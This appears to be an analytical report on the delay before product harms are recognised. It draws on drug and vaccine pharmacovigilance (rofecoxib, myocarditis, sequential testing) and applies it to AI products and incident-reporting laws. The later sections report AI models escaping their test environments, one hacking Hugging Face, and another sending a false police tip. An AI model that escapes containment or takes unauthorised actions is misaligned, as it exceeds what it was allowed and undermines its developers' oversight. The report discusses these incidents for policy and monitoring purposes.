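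If ChatGPT's users grew steadily to 100 million over those first two months, they accumulated about 8 million person-years, nearly twice the number needed in the suicide example. The speed of exposure was therefore closer to that of mass vaccination than to that of an ordinary drug launch. But a vaccine dose is a fixed amount, while chatbot use can range from asking for one recipe a month to talking for six hours a day.

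If a harm affects only heavy users, the estimate should count only them. If one in a thousand of 800 million weekly users relies on a chatbot for most of their companionship, that is 800,000 people. Detecting a 10% rise in their suicide rate would take about five and a half years, even with perfect records. It would take less time if their background rate were higher than average, as seems likely. Using all 800 million users in the formula would wrongly give an estimate of two days.

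### What more users cannot shorten

Both vaccine harms appeared quickly. The median time from vaccination to first symptoms was 8 days for the clots and 3 days for the reported myocarditis cases. If the clots had taken five years to form, nobody could have found them in 2021, no matter how many people had received the vaccine.

Latency sets a lower limit on the time to first report. Suppose a product has no effect on suicide for the first three years of use and then raises the rate by 10%. If a million people all start on the same day, detection takes 3 years plus 4.4, or 7.4 years. With a billion people, it takes 3 years and two days, which is only about 60% less time for a thousand times as many users.

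More users can slightly speed up discovery when latency varies from person to person, because a larger group includes more people who fall ill unusually early. Some women, for example, developed the implant lymphoma well before the median of 8 years. A forecaster should use the short end of the latency range to estimate the time to first report, but recognition of the harm may have to wait for more typical cases.

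Person-years can also hide the difference between many short exposures and a few long ones. A billion people who use a product for one day add up to about as many person-years as 2.7 million people who use it for a year. But the billion people would provide almost no evidence about a harm that builds up with use, such as the slow loss of a skill people no longer practice. ChatGPT turned four in November 2026, so no amount of data could yet show the effects of using it for five years.

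### When models last only months

A drug stays chemically the same for decades, so evidence about it accumulates. AI companies replace their models within months. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. People who used ChatGPT throughout that time used more than one model.

A product with hundreds of millions of users may still get plenty of exposure in a few months, but a smaller product may not. Suppose a coding agent has 3 million users and gets a new model every four months. Each model accumulates a million person-years of use, less than a quarter of what researchers need to detect the 10% rise in the suicide example. Five models together would provide enough if they all caused that rise. But if only one of the five did, the average rise would be 2%, and researchers would need 110 million person-years, or about 37 years of use.

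Harms that take a long time to appear are hard to trace to a particular model. After a year, the responsible model may no longer be available, and the person harmed may have used two or three others. Companies can also change a model's instructions or safety filters without renaming it, so even a complete list of releases would not show every change.

When a company moves millions of people to a new model on a known date, researchers can compare the same people before and after the switch, which avoids much of the bias that comes from comparing users with non-users. This comparison works for harms that appear within days or weeks, such as a jump in deleted files after an update to a coding agent.

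For a harm that most chatbots probably share, such as emotional dependence, a forecaster should combine the exposure from all versions and measure time from the product's first release. If a fault is specific to one model, the forecaster should measure from that model's release. The company may replace the model before anyone recognizes the fault, in which case the harm ends without a discovery date.

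## How reporting and monitoring change the lag in medicine

Regulators have long relied on spontaneous reports from patients, clinicians and companies, which involve no systematic search for cases. Under the alternative, active surveillance, researchers repeatedly search health records for excess harm among a product's users. This can find some harms years earlier, but the time taken to find a harm is only part of the delay.

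### Where spontaneous reports get lost

Before anyone can report a harm, a patient or clinician has to notice a problem and suspect the product. The report can then go to the manufacturer, a professional commission or a public authority, as *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* describes. It ends up in a database such as EudraVigilance, which the European Medicines Agency runs. Analysts search the database for harms reported unusually often with one product.

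Hospitals do not record many of the harms that patients suffer. Reviewers for the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) identified harms among hospitalized Medicare patients from all kinds of care, not only drugs and devices. According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, hospitals had recorded only about half of these harms in any reporting or surveillance system, often because staff did not think of the event as harm. TechTarget gave the missed share as 49%, down from 86% in the inspector general's 2012 report.

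More cases are lost between hospitals' own records and outside authorities. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that, of the 94 events hospitals had recorded, the rules required them to report 15 to outside authorities, and they reported 5.

The best overall estimate of under-reporting for drugs still comes from *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), which reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. The studies compared the reactions found by intensive searching with those that reached the official reporting system. The median share missing from the system was 94%, and the middle half of the studies lay between 82% and 98%. In the 19 studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was 85%, which is probably the better starting point for forecasting serious harms.

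The share of side effects that gets reported varies widely from one harm to another. *Empirical estimation of under-reporting* (2017) estimated that between 0.01% and 44% of side effects from statins, a family of cholesterol drugs, reached the FDA, depending on the drug and the effect. Even severe reactions can go unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away, and it is hard for doctors to miss. Yet the review *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which only 4% of 674 cases reached the national monitoring program.

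If a regulator needs a fixed number of reports before it acts, and use of the product is steady, the wait is almost seven times as long when 85% of cases go unreported as when every case is reported. It is about 17 times as long when 94% go unreported.

### Device reports that arrive late

According to RAPS, manufacturers submit more than 95% of the reports in the FDA's medical device database, and they normally have 30 days to do so after learning of an event.

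*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined how well manufacturers met the 30-day reporting deadline, using 4.4 million reports that the FDA received from September 2019 through December 2022. Of these, 71% arrived within 30 days, 4.5% took 31 to 180 days, and 9.1% took more than 180 days. The remaining 15.5% had missing or invalid dates.

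About 600,000 adverse event reports, or 16% of those with usable dates, are known to have missed the deadline. They include 1,004 deaths. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* gives a total of more than 1.2 million, which counts every report without a valid date as late.

A six-month delay matters little for a harm that takes a decade to recognize, but it matters more for high-risk devices, whose median time from approval to recall was 2.6 years in the study by Mooghali and colleagues. Among reports with valid dates, 22.4% of those about the riskiest class of device were late, compared with 6.9% for the least risky class. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for 54.8% of the late reports, according to HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* (2025). Lateness is therefore a minor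 problem for most devices, but for a few it could hide a large cluster of injuries.

Everhart's figures also measure the delay from when the manufacturer hears of an event. They leave out the time a patient or hospital took to tell the manufacturer, and every case that nobody reported.

### Rofecoxib

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, was a painkiller designed to cause fewer stomach ulcers than older arthritis drugs. The FDA approved it in May 1999. According to the FDA's *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers* (2004), the data at approval covered about 5,000 patients on the drug and showed no increase in heart attacks or strokes. But David Graham, an FDA safety scientist, later told a Senate committee that one Merck trial before approval had found nearly seven times the risk of heart attack (*Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*). Both accounts could be true, since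 a ratio that large in a single trial can come from a few cases.

Stronger evidence came from VIGOR, a Merck trial that compared high-dose rofecoxib with an older painkiller, naproxen, in about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. About 0.5% of the rofecoxib group had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of the naproxen group. The FDA received the results in June 2000, 13 months after it approved rofecoxib.

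VIGOR had no placebo group. Sandra Kweder, deputy director of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, explained to the same committee that patients on a placebo would have had no pain relief. Without a placebo group, the trial couldn't show whether rofecoxib had raised the risk or naproxen had lowered it. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart.

For that explanation to account for the entire fivefold difference, naproxen would have had to prevent four in five heart attacks. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004) pooled the evidence in the order it had appeared. In observational studies, naproxen users had only about 14% fewer heart attacks. In the trials completed by the end of 2000, which included 20,742 patients and 52 heart attacks, rofecoxib more than doubled the risk of heart attack.

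Trials against placebo avoid the naproxen question. HealthDay's *Rofecoxib Cardiovascular Risk Apparent in Late 2000* describes a later analysis of 30 such trials, 21 of which had finished by December 2000. By then, patients on rofecoxib had 2.18 times the placebo group's rate of death or cardiovascular clotting events. As more data came in, the ratio fell to 1.35 by June 2001, and it was 1.43 in September 2004. Someone monitoring the trials in December 2000 would have correctly concluded that rofecoxib raised the risk, but would have overestimated by how much.

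An FDA advisory committee discussed VIGOR in February 2001. That September, according to CBS News, the agency sent Merck a warning letter about promotion that played down the heart findings. The FDA added the findings to the label in April 2002, almost three years after approval. Graham complained that they were not in the "Warnings" section and that the change had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

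Meanwhile Graham and the health insurer Kaiser Permanente spent nearly three years studying heart attacks in Kaiser's patient records. In August 2004 they reported that high-dose rofecoxib carried 3.7 times the risk of a rival drug, celecoxib, and that low-dose rofecoxib carried 1.5 times the risk. Graham testified that FDA managers pressed for different conclusions. Kweder said that agency scientists had questioned the study's design and that Graham had revised the conclusions voluntarily.

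APPROVe, the trial that settled the dispute, was meant to test whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel. It had 2,600 patients and a placebo group. *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* reports that cardiovascular events were almost twice as common on the drug, with 16 extra events per 1,000 patients treated for up to three years. The difference appeared only after 18 months of treatment. Merck withdrew rofecoxib on 30 September 2004, 64 months after approval and 51 months after VIGOR's results reached the FDA.

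### Why doctors did not report the heart attacks

Graham applied the risks in Merck's trials to American use of rofecoxib and estimated 88,000 to 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths, or about 16,000 to 26,000 a year. Almost a million Americans go to hospital with a heart attack every year (Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues, *The Tell-Tale Heart*, 2007), so even on Graham's estimate, the drug raised the national total by only 2% or 3%.

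No individual doctor could have noticed that rofecoxib raised the risk of heart attacks. Most patients taking it had arthritis and many were old, so a heart attack in one of them would not have seemed unusual. Doctors who didn't suspect the drug had no reason to report the heart attack.

Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, searched the World Health Organization's global database of spontaneous reports. The first report naming rofecoxib as the suspected cause of an acute heart attack arrived in late 2003, and the statistical signal appeared only in the last quarter of 2004, after the drug had left the market. Of 2,422 such reports, 93% concerned heart attacks that happened before the withdrawal but were reported after the risk became public.

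The global database may make spontaneous reporting look worse than it was. Patadia and colleagues don't list plain "myocardial infarction" among their search terms, which could explain why the first report came so late. In Australia, spontaneous reports produced a statistical signal within three years of the drug's arrival, before the decisive trial.

### What health records could have shown

Rofecoxib had plenty of users, but regulators lacked a routine way to link prescriptions to heart attacks. Suppose 4 in every 1,000 older patients have a heart attack each year without the drug, and the drug raises that rate by half. Researchers would need about 6,200 person-years to detect the increase, using the formula for a small rise in a common harm, 6.18 × *b* ÷ *d*². A network of European health databases that Patadia and colleagues studied had recorded 5,562 person-years of rofecoxib use by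 the end of 2000.

Several teams have since gone back to old records to see when the harm became visible.

| Evidence | First signal | Years before withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Heart-attack admissions at two Boston hospitals (Brownstein and colleagues) | January 2000 | 4.7 |
| European health databases (Patadia and colleagues) | Third quarter of 2000 | About 4 |
| Danish records (Abbasi and colleagues) | Early 2001 | 3.5 |
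| UK records, each patient compared with themselves (Moslemzadeh and colleagues) | Within 2 years of launch | About 3 |
| UK records, patients compared with other patients (Moslemzadeh and colleagues) | Within 3 years of launch | About 2 |
| Global spontaneous reports (Patadia and colleagues) | Last quarter of 2004 | None |

The earliest date is the least convincing. Brownstein and colleagues counted all heart attacks at the two hospitals without linking them to prescriptions. Admissions crossed the alarm threshold eight months after rofecoxib's launch, when they were 9.3% above expectation. But the researchers had set the threshold to give one false alarm every 50 months on average, so the chance of one in the first eight months was roughly 15%. Admissions were 18.5% higher while the drug was on sale, far more than the 2% or 3% that Graham's national estimate implies, so something else probably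 contributed. Admissions fell back after the withdrawal, which supports a link, but that evidence was not available to anyone monitoring in 2000.

The European signal has a similar weakness. Patadia and colleagues found 4.5 times the expected rate of heart attacks in the third quarter of 2000, but the ratio later settled at around 2. Their method did not correct for other differences between users and non-users, and they acknowledge that the increase might reflect bias. They note that getting access to the data could have taken another six months to a year.

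Abbasi and colleagues (2025) found a signal in Danish records three and a half years before rofecoxib was withdrawn. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real-World Data*, used UK records and did more to reduce bias. One of their two methods compared each patient's rofecoxib use just before a heart attack or similar event with the same patient's use in other periods, which removes the effect of lasting traits such as sex. It gave a signal after two years. The other method matched 3,218 patients who had such an event with similar patients who had not, and gave a signal after three years. Over the whole period, the first method estimated an 83% increase in risk and the second an 18% increase. Because these estimates differ so much, the UK data are better evidence that records could have revealed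 a problem by 2001 or 2002 than of how large the problem was.

### Testing the same data again and again

A monitoring system has to test its data repeatedly to catch a harm as soon as possible, but each test is another chance of a false alarm. If researchers test a harmless product 20 times at the usual 5% significance level as the data build up, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 25%.

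Sequential testing fixes this by raising the bar. A common version, the maximized sequential probability ratio test, gives each look at the data a score:

*c* × ln(*c* ÷ *μ*) − (*c* − *μ*)

Here *c* is the number of cases among users and *μ* is the number researchers would expect if the product were harmless. The score counts only when *c* is larger than *μ*. For a single test at the 5% level, a score of about 1.35 would be enough. Researchers set a higher threshold for repeated tests, so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period is 5%.

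Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, used this test on vaccine recipients. By the end of September 2021, Koreans aged 18 to 39 had 11 recorded cases of myocarditis after a first mRNA dose, compared with the 1.59 predicted from past rates. The team ignored small increases, and its published scores are consistent with a margin of 50% above the predicted count, which makes *μ* about 2.39. The score is then 11 × ln(11 ÷ 2.39) − (11 − 2.39), or about 8.2, which was high enough to count as a signal.

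The higher threshold delays detection because a real harm needs more cases to reach it. In *Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks* (2007), Brown and colleagues replayed old data from nine US health plans as if they were monitoring drugs, including rofecoxib and cerivastatin, in real time. Four of five known harms produced a signal, between 13 and 39 months after the simulated monitoring began.

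### Whether the researchers had an unfair advantage

In all these reanalyses, the researchers already knew which harm to look for. Someone monitoring a new painkiller in 1999 might have watched for ulcers and kidney damage instead, and would have had to choose definitions and comparison groups without knowing which ones would work. Researchers also often study rofecoxib because the delay was so bad, which probably makes their estimates of the time saved larger than usual.

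Researchers can check whether a method raises false alarms by testing it on negative controls, which are outcomes or drug pairs with no known link. Brown and colleagues tested two negative controls and found no signal in either. This is only mildly reassuring, because a method with a 50% false-alarm rate would pass both tests a quarter of the time.

The Korean team's control was colonic diverticulitis, an inflammation of the bowel that has no known link to vaccination. The team found no signal for it in any age group or for any dose. With up to 36 combinations of age, vaccine type and dose, and no correction for testing so many, one or two false alarms would not have been surprising. But this result can't rule out every bias. News about myocarditis may have led doctors to diagnose it more often without affecting how often they diagnosed diverticulitis.

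Prospective monitoring is a better answer to the objection, because researchers choose the outcomes before they know the results. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has run sequential tests on weekly vaccine data since the mid-2000s. Jeong and colleagues report that its first analyses of COVID-19 vaccines found no signals, but longer follow-up found myocarditis after mRNA vaccines and Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after Janssen's. An FDA program found a signal for heart attacks in people aged 65 and over, but it disappeared when researchers adjusted for time trends and pandemic-era background rates. So the method can detect harms without hindsight, but sometimes late, and people have to investigate its false alarms.

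Researchers still have to choose which harms to monitor, and it is hard to predict the right ones. For example, monitoring only the harms listed in Japan's risk management plans would have missed most of the serious reactions that companies later added to drug labels.

### Signals and official recognition in Korea

Jeong and colleagues linked Korea's vaccination registry to its national insurance claims, covering more than 43 million people. They tested for harms retrospectively, using the data that had reached the system by the end of each month, and compared the date of the first signal for each harm with the date Korean authorities recognized it.

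| Vaccine type and harm | First signal | Official recognition | Signal came |
|---|---|---|---|
| mRNA, myocarditis | 30 September 2021 | 14 March 2022 | 5.5 months earlier |
| Protein-based, myocarditis | 30 June 2022 | 29 December 2022 | 6 months earlier |
| Viral vector, anaphylaxis | 30 April 2021 | Start of vaccination, February 2021 | 2 months later |
| mRNA, anaphylaxis | 30 June 2021 | Start of vaccination, February 2021 | 4 months later |

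According to the paper's abstract, the signals for both harms appeared before official safety actions. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's own account of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, because the authorities accepted that link from the first day. Monitoring could therefore not have discovered the risk, though it could have measured it.

The gain for myocarditis is also smaller than it looks, because the FDA had put the risk on its vaccine fact sheets in June 2021, three months before the Korean signal. A Korean doctor who followed foreign news would already have known. The signal for the protein-based vaccine rested on two cases after each dose. Jeong and colleagues add that insurance claims can take three months, and sometimes more than six, to become available. That delay would cancel most or all of the time saved.

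### How many years monitoring saves

If the harm is a common illness that hospitals record reliably, such as a heart attack, good monitoring could plausibly lead to its recognition about two years sooner, with a reasonable range of one to three years. The raw lead times for rofecoxib are mostly two to four years, but they were calculated with hindsight and mostly leave out the time spent waiting for data. The Kaiser study supports a similar figure. If a standing system had taken up the same question after the advisory committee met in February 2001 and answered it within a year, the answer would have come two and a half years before the study's.

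Discovering a harm two or three years sooner can prevent many cases. Based on the annual prescription counts in Brownstein's paper, Americans filled 52% of their rofecoxib prescriptions after 2001. If the harm was proportional to prescriptions, a withdrawal at the end of 2001 would have prevented about 46,000 to 73,000 of the cases in Graham's estimate.

For a rare harm that doctors are already watching for, monitoring shortens the lag by closer to a few months, and may not shorten it at all. Monitoring also can't find a harm that never enters the records, or make one with a long latency appear sooner. The lymphoma around breast implants, for example, would have taken years to appear under any system.

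Monitoring does the least to shorten the time people take to act on evidence they already have. The VIGOR results reached the FDA before most of the signals in the reanalyses, and rofecoxib stayed on sale for another 51 months. Graham testified that eight days before the withdrawal, a senior FDA manager called the Kaiser result "a scientific rumor". A forecaster who expects good monitoring of a common, well-recorded harm can subtract about two years from the estimated time to recognition, but should subtract less from the time to action unless there is reason to think the regulator or company will respond promptly.

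## Who reports and who looks for harms from AI products

AI companies have more detailed records of how people use their products than any drug regulator has of how people use drugs, but nobody routinely links those records to what later happens to the users. People outside the companies learn of harms mostly from complaints, news stories, lawsuits and the companies' own announcements. Several laws now require companies to report incidents, but they mainly cover rare and severe ones.

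### What company logs can show

A chatbot company can usually see each conversation, along with its date, the account and the model version. Its safety teams can run automated classifiers over the conversations to find warning signs that no user has complained about. The company also knows how many people used the product, so it can calculate how common those signs are among users.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. Spontaneous reports could not have produced this figure. But the estimate doesn't show whether ChatGPT harmed any of these people, many of whom would have been suicidal anyway. OpenAI also can't see what they did after they closed the app.

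The figure also depends heavily on the classifier. Suppose a company screens a million users, 1,500 of whom are in crisis. The classifier flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, which makes 1,350 correct flags and 9,985 false ones. If an update raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.1%, the total number of flags rises by about 9% even though the users haven't changed. Forecasters should therefore be wary of any trend in such figures unless the company used the same classifier throughout.

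Some AI use leaves no central log. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where its maker can't see the conversations. Companies also delete some chats, and they promise some business customers not to keep any of theirs.

A company may be slow to notice a problem even when it has the records. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police during testing in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The company was running the model itself, so the evidence had presumably been in its own records since July. Because the incident happened in testing, it doesn't show how long discovery takes after a product's release.

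Companies also have a legal reason to keep quiet about harms. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that a company that writes candid accounts of the harm its AI has done creates evidence for anyone who later sues it. Many companies instead collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm". McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability. That might make products safer, but outsiders would learn nothing more about the harms.

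### What people outside the companies can see

User complaints can reveal a harm within hours if users notice it and blame the product. A programmer whose coding agent deletes the wrong files will probably do both, but someone who is slowly losing touch with friends may not notice the change or connect it to the product. Few complaints reach public authorities. *WIRED* found that the US Federal Trade Commission had received only 200 that mentioned ChatGPT between January 2023 and August 2025.

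Journalists can connect cases that no single user or doctor would link, but they favor dramatic ones. Public databases have the same bias because they rely largely on news coverage. McGregor founded the best known, the AI Incident Database, which holds more than a thousand incidents. McGregor writes that, after eight years, companies and governments have not contributed their own data as hoped. A rise in database entries and a rise in news stories are therefore not independent signs of a growing problem.

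Lawsuits are slower but can bring out evidence nobody else can get. A family can attach a relative's whole chat history to a complaint, and a court can order a company to hand over internal documents. In a copyright case, a federal court ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. Governments can sue too. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over a hack its AI agents had carried out less than four months earlier, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026). CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported an earlier demand for evidence. But lawsuits provide little information about how common a harm is, and a settlement can end a case before the evidence becomes public.

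Outside researchers can test a model themselves, but they can't normally see other people's conversations with it. They rely on chats donated by volunteers, on experiments, or on a company's cooperation. In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a trial in which about 1,000 people used ChatGPT for 28 days. If a trial of that size found no cases of some harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 333, by the rule of three. The trial would also miss harms that take longer than a month to appear. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to certain data, but only from services that the European Commission has designated as very large platforms or search engines.

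Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, mostly test what models can do, often before release. These tests can reveal a dangerous ability before anyone has used it, but not what effects a model has had on its users. The institutes are also short of money. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) notes that the US institute had a budget of $10 million in fiscal year 2024, while Anthropic had secured a $4 billion investment from Amazon.

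The table compares the channels. The speeds are rough judgments.

| Channel | Best at finding | Main gap | Can it count users? | Time to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company logs and safety teams | Warning signs in conversations | What happens offline | Yes | Days to never |
| User complaints | Faults that users notice | Harms that users don't blame on the product | No, unless the company adds the number | Hours if posted publicly |
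| News reports | Dramatic cases | Common or undramatic harms | No | Days to months |
| Lawsuits | Detailed evidence on single cases | Harms that are hard to prove | Sometimes, through court-ordered disclosure | Months to years |
| Public databases | Repeated types of failure | Anything the press missed | No | Days to months after the news |
| Outside researchers | Causes and mechanisms | Rare or slow harms | Only their own participants | Months to years |
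| Government institutes | Dangerous abilities | Effects on actual users | Rarely | Weeks to months |

### What companies must report by law

The EU's AI Act has separate reporting duties for models and for systems built with them. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs to this group. A serious incident is one that leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

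A voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's safety chapter, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists deadlines of 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on severity, including 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches and 10 days for deaths. Developers must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

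The Act's other reporting duty covers "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The reporting duty can have little effect until those rules apply. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) criticizes the postponement for only giving the EU more time. The regulation did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which matter more for chatbots.

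California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its text, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also file reports through the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page. The office must review developers' reports and "may" review the public's.

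SB 53 defines critical safety incidents narrowly. They include deaths or injuries caused by stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If a chatbot contributed to 200 suicides in 200 separate conversations, the company would probably not have to report them under this law.

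New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to METR. Illinois has also enacted an incident reporting requirement, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Medical-device rules apply only if a company intends its software to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. They would normally cover an app sold as a treatment for depression, but not a general chatbot that millions of depressed people confide in, even if the chatbot has the same effect on them.

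| Rule | What companies must report | Deadline | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | In force; the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days | Main high-risk rules postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
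| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 243 (companion chatbots) | Yearly number of referrals to crisis services | Annual | In force; first reports due from July 2027 |
| FDA device rules | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent | In force, but only for medical devices |

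SB 243 is the only law in the table that requires a routine count related to users' mental health. The count will be hard to interpret because referrals rise when more users are in crisis, but also when a company gains users or gets better at spotting crises.

### How the rules handled the first incidents

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. No California rule required OpenAI to disclose the hack, and the company did so voluntarily, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials said the hack didn't meet the reporting threshold in that law, SB 53. OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, then asked California to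 extend it to models still in training or evaluation.

OpenAI did notify the EU of the hack under the AI Act, according to Euractiv. This makes sense, since the Code of Practice covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody is hurt. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission used its enforcement powers for the first time a few weeks later, to demand information from leading developers. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that a Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model in extreme cases.

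The reach of those powers is still disputed. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that the EU's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered the incidents. One difficulty is that a model in internal testing is not yet on the market. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission was asking both companies how many incidents there had been and where the EU was affected, so it probably didn't have a full count of its own.

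In the United States, a White House task force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put an official in charge of designing a process. Three federal agencies also published voluntary guidance. According to Hoefer, the guidance covers cases in which an AI agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. It also covers near misses.

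A shorter deadline would have made little difference to how soon the false police tip was reported. SB 53's 15-day limit starts when the developer discovers an incident, so even if the tip had qualified, the limit would not have started until late September. Replacing 15 days with New York's 72 hours would shorten the wait by at most 12 days, but Anthropic took about two months to detect the tip. Reporting laws can shorten the delay before detection only if they also make companies look for problems.

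No official statistics under these laws seem to be available yet. California must publish its first annual summary by 1 January 2027, and California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists no filing so far. The summary will be anonymized and aggregated, and the underlying reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, so outsiders may not be able to tell which product an incident involved. Because the threshold is so high, a count of zero would be weak evidence that the products are safe.

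Unofficial counts range from dozens to tens of thousands. Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (2026) reported the higher figure in September. Two months later, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) referred to "dozens" of recent incidents in which models had escaped testing and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. Both could be right, because a security incident can be much smaller than an escape. The governor's office recommended a broader duty to report, independent testing, and a power to order emergency shutdowns.

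### AI products compared with drugs

Drug regulators have five things that make it possible to find a harm in scattered reports. AI has partial versions of some of them.

| | Drugs | AI products |
|---|---|---|
| Coded vocabulary of harms | A shared medical dictionary, MedDRA | Several schemes, none of them standard |
| Record of who used what | Prescriptions and insurance claims | Detailed logs, held separately by each company |
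| Linked health outcomes | Yes, in some countries and health plans | No routine link |
| Duty to report | Broad, for serious reactions that companies learn of | Mostly severe incidents, with rules that differ by place |
| Body that analyzes reports | National regulators and the World Health Organization's program | The EU's AI Office and state agencies for mandatory reports; nonprofits for public ones |

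A shared vocabulary matters because analysts look for harms by counting similar reports. Suppose 30 people report that a chatbot has taken over their social lives, and reviewers file ten reports under "addiction", ten under "emotional dependence" and ten under "isolation". If analysts investigate only categories with at least 20 reports, they will miss the pattern. MedDRA solves this by grouping tens of thousands of specific terms under broader ones. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that there was no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. It counts events that could have caused harm but didn't.

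Records of AI use are in some ways more detailed than records of prescription drug use. A chatbot log shows what the user typed and how the model replied, to the second, while a prescription record shows that a patient collected a drug but not whether the patient took it. However, no single company can measure a person's total exposure when that person uses several chatbots, shares an account with family, or uses a chatbot without an account.

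The most serious gap is that nobody can match chatbot use with suicides, hospital admissions or job losses the way researchers in Korea matched vaccinations with insurance claims. Without such matching, a harm that looks like an ordinary illness could go unnoticed for years.

The analysis of reports is also less developed. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, lists design choices California still has to make, including how to triage information about AI incidents. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) reviewed SB 53, the EU rules and incident frameworks from other industries to derive eight criteria for when an incident deserves an international response. Criteria that officials apply to one incident at a time can work well for a cyberattack, but they are poorly suited to a small rise in a common harm, because no single case would stand out.

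### Where AI companies have an advantage

AI companies can run experiments on a scale that drug makers can't. When a company releases a new model, it can give it to a random half of its users for a week and compare them with the other half. Because the split is random, the two groups should otherwise be alike.

Suppose 0.15% of users normally show signs of a suicidal crisis in a given week, and the new model raises that by a twentieth. Using the earlier formula, and doubling the result because the company has to measure both groups, it would need about 3.3 million users in each:

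2 × 6.18 × 0.0015 ÷ 0.000075² ≈ 3.3 million

A chatbot with hundreds of millions of weekly users could easily reach that number. But the experiment would detect a change in what people type rather than in how many die, so a model that made users hide their distress could appear safer.

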